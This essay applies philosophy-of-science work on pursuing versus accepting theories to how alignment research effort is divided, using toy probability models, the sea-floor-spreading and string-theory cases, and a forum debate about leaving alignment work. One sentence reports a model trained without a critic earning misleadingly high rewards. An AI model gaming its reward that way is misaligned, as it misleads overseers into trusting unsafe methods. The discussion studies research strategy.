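The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it, for example by testing it or applying it to new problems. According to *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup, 2017), Laudan was answering people who thought science was irrational because scientists take up theories that have less evidence than their rivals, or several incompatible theories at once. Neither habit is irrational if the scientists are only pursuing the theories. A physicist, for instance, can accept the established theory while working full-time on its competitor.

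Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, describes several ways in which pursuing an idea differs from believing it. People can usually choose what to work on, but not what to believe. A researcher can rationally test ten mutually exclusive hypotheses to find out which is true, but can't rationally believe all ten. People can also work on an idea that is still too vague to be true or false, as many alignment proposals are.

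Lichtenstein (2021) argues in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is better are often disagreeing about which one deserves more work. A theory's success is how well it explains and predicts now. Whether it is worth pursuing depends on how well it might do later, whether it addresses important questions, and whether it gives researchers a good way to approach them.

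One of Lichtenstein's cases is the dispute over sea-floor spreading in the 1960s. According to this theory, new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves outwards. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, combined it with the idea that the earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Some rocks keep the direction the field had when they formed, so the ocean floor should have stripes of alternating magnetisation on both sides of a ridge. This would explain some puzzling magnetic measurements.

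Researchers at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Laboratory resisted Harry Hess's proposal of sea-floor spreading. Many of the rock and sediment samples they had collected from near the Mid-Atlantic Ridge seemed much too old for crust that had only just formed. Lichtenstein thinks both sides could have agreed that this was a serious problem. They differed over whether a model had to explain those samples immediately or could leave them until later. Hess suspected that some samples were mislabelled or wrongly dated. He was partly right, since one that the laboratory had dated at about 30 million years turned out to be about 3 million years old. Other samples really were older than expected, but geologists had already accepted continental drift by the time they had to complicate the theory to explain them.

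James Heirtzler, who worked at Lamont, later said that he and his colleagues "were data-oriented" and that theories of sea-floor spreading had little bearing on their daily work. This supports Lichtenstein's reading, although Heirtzler was recalling it after the theory had been accepted. Lichtenstein also accepts that the Lamont researchers' doubts about sea-floor spreading affected what they chose to work on, so belief did play a part. Still, the case shows that people could agree about a theory's main defect and make different decisions about whether to work on it.

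Lichtenstein also points out that calling a theory a failure can mean either that it has been unsuccessful so far or that it is unable to continue, like a failed business. Poor results so far are evidence that a theory is unable to continue, but a theory can do badly for years and still have a future. A critic who lists an alignment method's disappointing results has shown only that it has been unsuccessful so far.

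### The string theory controversy

Cabrera thinks a similar confusion explains much of the argument over string theory, which describes the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings. The theory might unify gravity with the other fundamental forces, which physicists have wanted to do for decades. But a decisive test would need energies far beyond what any existing particle accelerator can reach. The theory also has around 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, and nobody knows which, if any, describes our universe.

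Supporters and critics agree on these facts. The physicist Lee Smolin concluded that something had gone wrong with the profession, and blamed groupthink and career incentives for string theory's popularity. The philosopher Richard Dawid argued instead that string theorists had begun to assess theories in new, non-empirical ways. For example, they count it in the theory's favour that nobody has found another way to unify the forces.

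According to Cabrera, both sides confuse reasons to believe string theory with reasons to work on it. Dawid writes of physicists' "trust" in the theory, which could mean that they think it is true or that they think it is worth studying. The lack of alternatives is a questionable reason to think string theory is true, but a much better reason to study it. If physicists are only claiming that the theory is worth studying, they haven't abandoned the scientific method, and they don't need a new one.

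This resolves part of the disagreement, but it doesn't determine how many physicists should study string theory. Smolin wanted more of them to develop theories that they could test with current technology, and someone can want that too without confusing pursuing a theory with believing it. Cabrera also allows that the sociological causes Smolin describes may be part of the explanation. In alignment, even after everyone agrees that an approach is worth some work, researchers still have to decide how many people should work on it.

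### Weighing gains against costs

In 1879 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated this as a problem in economics, asking how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of money, time and energy. He later argued that researchers should often test an unlikely hypothesis early if it is easy to refute, because they will lose little time and can then concentrate on the others. But he thought some ideas were too unlikely to bother with, and would answer "I haven't time to make gold" to a man who claimed he could make it from lead.

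Nyrup develops this into a mathematical model. Researchers who study a hypothesis may accept it, reject it or remain undecided, and in each case it may be true or false. The model multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A hypothesis that is probably false can therefore still be worth studying because the answer matters a great deal or because a reliable test is available.

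Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, also compare expected gains with costs. If two projects cost the same, researchers should prefer the one with the larger expected gain, and if the gains are equal, they should prefer the one that costs less. When both differ, researchers have to weigh the gains against the costs. Duerr and Fischer suggest judging the likely gain by whether the idea might turn out to have the virtues of a good theory, such as explanatory power and coherence. They don't expect this to produce a single number, and they accept that competent people will weigh the virtues differently.

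Their approach handles neglected ideas better than Laudan's own rule, which was to pursue whichever line of research is currently solving problems fastest. General relativity made rapid progress for about a decade after 1915, then stagnated until the mid-1950s, when rapid progress resumed. Physicists following Laudan's rule would have left it alone during the slow decades. But a field can also progress slowly because hardly anyone is working on it, so its rate of progress is a poor guide to what another researcher could achieve. If Soares is right that almost nobody works on the central problems of alignment, slow progress on them is only weak evidence that more work would be wasted.

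Some projects are attractive because they will teach something important whatever happens. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or showed that it didn't exist. An alignment project would have a similar advantage if it were likely to produce either a working method or a clear explanation of why none can exist. Christiano said he would count either result as a victory.

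For most decisions about alignment, however, elegance and explanatory power matter less than whether a method will work by the time people need it, so the calculations below measure gain by the probability of success.

### Where the next year of work should go

To decide between approaches, a funder should compare how much the next unit of effort on each would raise the probability of success. The increase is always zero for an approach that cannot work, but for one that will probably fail it may be larger than for the favourite, because so many people are already working on the favourite.

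Suppose there are two approaches, A and B, and at most one of them is feasible. After n researcher-years of work, A succeeds with probability

0.5 × (1 − e^(−n/100)),

and after m researcher-years, B succeeds with probability

0.05 × (1 − e^(−m/20)).

No amount of work can raise A's chance of success above 50% or B's above 5%. Since they can't both succeed, the chance that one of them does is the sum of their chances.

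The first researcher-year on A adds about 0.5 percentage points, and the first on B adds about 0.25. All the early work should therefore go to A. But each further year on A adds less than the one before, and after about 69 years it adds no more than the first year on B would. Beyond that point the best division keeps the two gains equal, which means

0.005 × e^(−n/100) = 0.0025 × e^(−m/20).

Solving this shows that B should get about one in six of the researcher-years after the first 69.

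| Total researcher-years | Best number for B | Chance if all go to A | Chance with the best division | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 19.7% | 19.7% | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 31.6% | 31.8% | 0.16 |
| 200 | 22 | 43.2% | 44.9% | 1.7 |
| 400 | 55 | 49.1% | 53.1% | 4.0 |

Someone who thinks B cannot work will give all the effort to A. If B actually has a 5% chance of being feasible, this is still almost as good as the best division when only 100 researcher-years are available. With 400, it makes success 4 percentage points less likely than the best division would, while raising A's share from 300 to 400 adds only 1.6 points. The difference between "unlikely" and "impossible" therefore matters more as extra work on the leading approach becomes less useful.

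The curves are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the best division depends less on B's exact chance than one might expect. If B's ceiling were 1% instead of 5%, B should still get about 28 of the 400 researcher-years, although the gain would fall to about half a point. The division also depends on the assumption that at most one approach is feasible. If whether A works has no bearing on whether B does, B's success is sometimes unnecessary because A has succeeded too. B should then get about 45 researcher-years, for a gain of about 1.8 points.

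### Who will work on the unpopular approach

If all 400 researchers joined the approach they thought most likely to work, they would all choose A. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a scientific community should divide its members among rival theories or methods, and whether their personal interests would lead them towards or away from the best division. A community can be better off if a minority keeps working on a theory with weaker evidence than its rival, even though each member of that minority would be more likely to be right if they switched.

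Ambition can help produce such a minority. Suppose each of the 400 researchers works for one year, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to get the credit. If all 400 work on A, each has about a 0.12% chance of getting the credit, while the first person to move to B would have about a 0.25% chance. People would keep moving until the chances were equal, with about 29 on B. This is fewer than the ideal 55, but it would still gain about 3.5 of the possible 4 points.

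The calculation assumes that researchers know both curves and how many people are working on each approach. Weisberg, describing his project *Division of Cognitive Labor*, says that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's model and a later one by Michael Strevens. In Weisberg's own framework, scientists start without knowing which approaches are valuable and find out by exploring. Viola (2015), in *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor*, adds that individual choices alone don't determine how scientists divide among approaches, because institutions inside and outside science may play a major role. Moving scientists from one method to another is also hard. Someone who has spent years learning to analyse neural networks can't become a good complexity theorist in a month, so a funder who wants more work on B may have to start training people long before promising projects on A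 run out.

Disagreement can also spread researchers across different approaches. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought it was good that scientists weigh the merits of theories differently. If they all had the same standard for taking up a new theory, a low one would lead them to keep abandoning established theories before anyone could fix their problems, and a high one would stop anyone from trying anything new. An alignment researcher who is unreasonably optimistic about a neglected approach may therefore be useful to the field, as long as other people don't have to share that optimism.

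### Approaches that fail together

Spreading effort across several approaches helps less if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. If three approaches each have an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. But if all three work when one assumption is true and fail when it is false, the chance is only 10%. The table also shows two cases in between. Each approach has a 10% chance in every row.

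| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that each approach works if it is true | Chance that at least one of three works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 24.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

When approaches all depend on the same assumption, adding more of them cannot raise the overall chance of success above the chance that the assumption is true. Soares's hundred research programmes therefore had to be fairly uncorrelated. If they all needed an assumption with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that at least one would succeed would be at most 10%.

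Alignment approaches seem to share obstacles. Christiano applied the same failure story to both amplification and debate, so counting them as two separate chances of success is probably too optimistic. Many of the plans Soares reviewed also depend on there being no sharp left turn.

In the last row of the table, a fourth approach that relied on the same assumption would add nothing. An unrelated approach with only a 3% chance would add 2.7 percentage points, because there is a 90% chance that the others all fail. A funder with several promising but similar projects may therefore do better to support an unrelated one, even if it looks less promising than any of them. Testing the shared assumption directly may also be worthwhile, since a negative result would let everyone who relies on it move on to other work.

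### The costs of each kind of error

People can wrongly give up on an approach that would have worked, or persist with one that can't. In the example with 400 researcher-years, B has a 95% chance of being infeasible. If it is, the 55 years spent on it are wasted, and spending them on A would have raised the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points. But there is a 5% chance that B is feasible and A is not. In that case, giving up B would leave no chance of success, whereas 55 years of work on it would succeed about 94% of the time. With only 100 researcher-years, spending 5 of them on B lowers the chance of success by about 1 point if B is infeasible, and gives only a 23% chance of success if it is feasible. Weighted by their probabilities, that loss and gain are almost equal.

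Wrongly dismissing an approach can be hard to correct, because if nobody works on it, nobody produces the results that would show it deserves another look. Continuing to work on it at least produces evidence, although failures may take a long time to add up to a good reason to stop. This is a reason to keep a few people on an abandoned approach, or to write down what would justify returning to it, as the DeepMind team did for sparse autoencoders.

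Persistence also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. A popular approach attracts talented newcomers who might otherwise have started something different, and they learn to think about the problem in its terms. Worse, an approach that doesn't work may produce results that look like success, such as the misleadingly high rewards when Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic. If someone deploys a dangerous system because of such results, the research has done more harm than wasting money.

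Nyrup's model can include this risk, because one of its outcomes is accepting a false hypothesis. Nyrup mostly considers what researchers would learn, but the same calculation works for practical consequences. Suppose a method has a 5% chance of working. If it works, research has a 90% chance of showing this and otherwise settles nothing. If it doesn't work, research has a 90% chance of showing that, and a probability x of convincing developers that it does. Let adopting a working method be worth 100, correctly ruling out a bad one be worth 5, and relying on a bad one cost 100. The expected value of the research, before paying for it, is then

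0.05 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.95 × (0.9 × 5 − 100x).

If x is 2%, the expected value is about 6.9, so the research is worth doing if it takes little enough effort. If x is above about 9%, the expected value is negative, and the research would do net harm on average even if it took no effort. If the harm from relying on a bad method is 500 instead of 100, the 9% limit falls to about 1.8%.

Laudan's distinction suggests a way to reduce this danger without abandoning the research. A laboratory can pay people to work on debate when the evidence for it is weak, but require strong evidence before relying on it to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. These separate standards are hard to maintain when the company doing the research also wants to release the product, because its staff will be under pressure to treat a promising method as proven.

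### The argument for leaving alignment research

*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a forum post from the spring of 2022, asks how unlikely success would have to be before people should leave alignment research altogether. It describes four ways of preventing a catastrophe from AGI that each have an outside chance of working:

- persuading many AI researchers to work on safety instead of making AI more capable
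- solving the technical alignment problem
- rethinking ethics in search of a simple way to specify what is valuable
- getting countries to cooperate on building narrow AI services instead of one general system.

The post then describes someone who is over 99% sure that the approach they know best will fail, yet recommends that everyone keep working on it and ignore other approaches. Its author doesn't claim that this is Yudkowsky's position, but says it isn't obvious how his position differs. MIRI might have good reason to continue with alignment because its staff are best at it, but it could still have told other people to do something else.

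One commenter thought that MIRI had looked for alternatives and found that they seemed doomed too. Yudkowsky had suggested that anyone who hoped to stop AGI through policy should first get a ban on gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Nobody had managed this easier task, so the harder one looked hopeless. The post's author asked how much effort people worried about AI had put into such a ban. Even if getting it were only a twentieth as hard as solving alignment, the author doubted that their efforts so far would have been enough. The failure to get a ban is therefore weak evidence that a serious campaign would fail.

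Another commenter defended starting with the easier problem, because a campaign for the ban would meet many of the same obstacles as a campaign against AGI. The post's author replied that there might not be time to run one campaign after the other, because if the first took eight years to succeed, it could be too late to start the second.

The commenters also disagreed about how to group the options. One treated every way of stopping AGI through governance as a single category, and suspected that Yudkowsky thought it even less likely to succeed than safe AGI. The post's author replied that calling a whole category hopeless requires an argument that applies to everything in it. The author was just as sceptical about treating technical alignment as one approach, since debate and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have little in common. The reply is fair when someone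 claims that a category is a non-starter, but someone who is merely pessimistic about governance doesn't need such a strong argument and might reasonably rely on a general impression of how governments behave.

The post is right that great pessimism about alignment is a reason to examine the alternatives. But a 1% chance of success doesn't by itself show that people should leave, because that also depends on how much their own work would raise that chance and how much it would help elsewhere. If the alternatives are equally unlikely to succeed but have far fewer people working on them, moving some researchers could help a great deal. Someone with rare mathematical skills and no talent for politics may still do better to stay, even if alignment looks worse overall. Yudkowsky and Soares later turned to policy in their 2025 book.

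The choice is also less stark than the post's title suggests because, as another commenter pointed out, progress on governance can give technical work more time. In the example with approaches A and B, a delay that allowed 400 researcher-years of work instead of 100 would raise the chance of success from about 32% to 53%. No way of dividing the original 100 researcher-years would come close to 53%. If neither approach could work, the extra time would not help either one, and people would need a different approach or a permanent delay.
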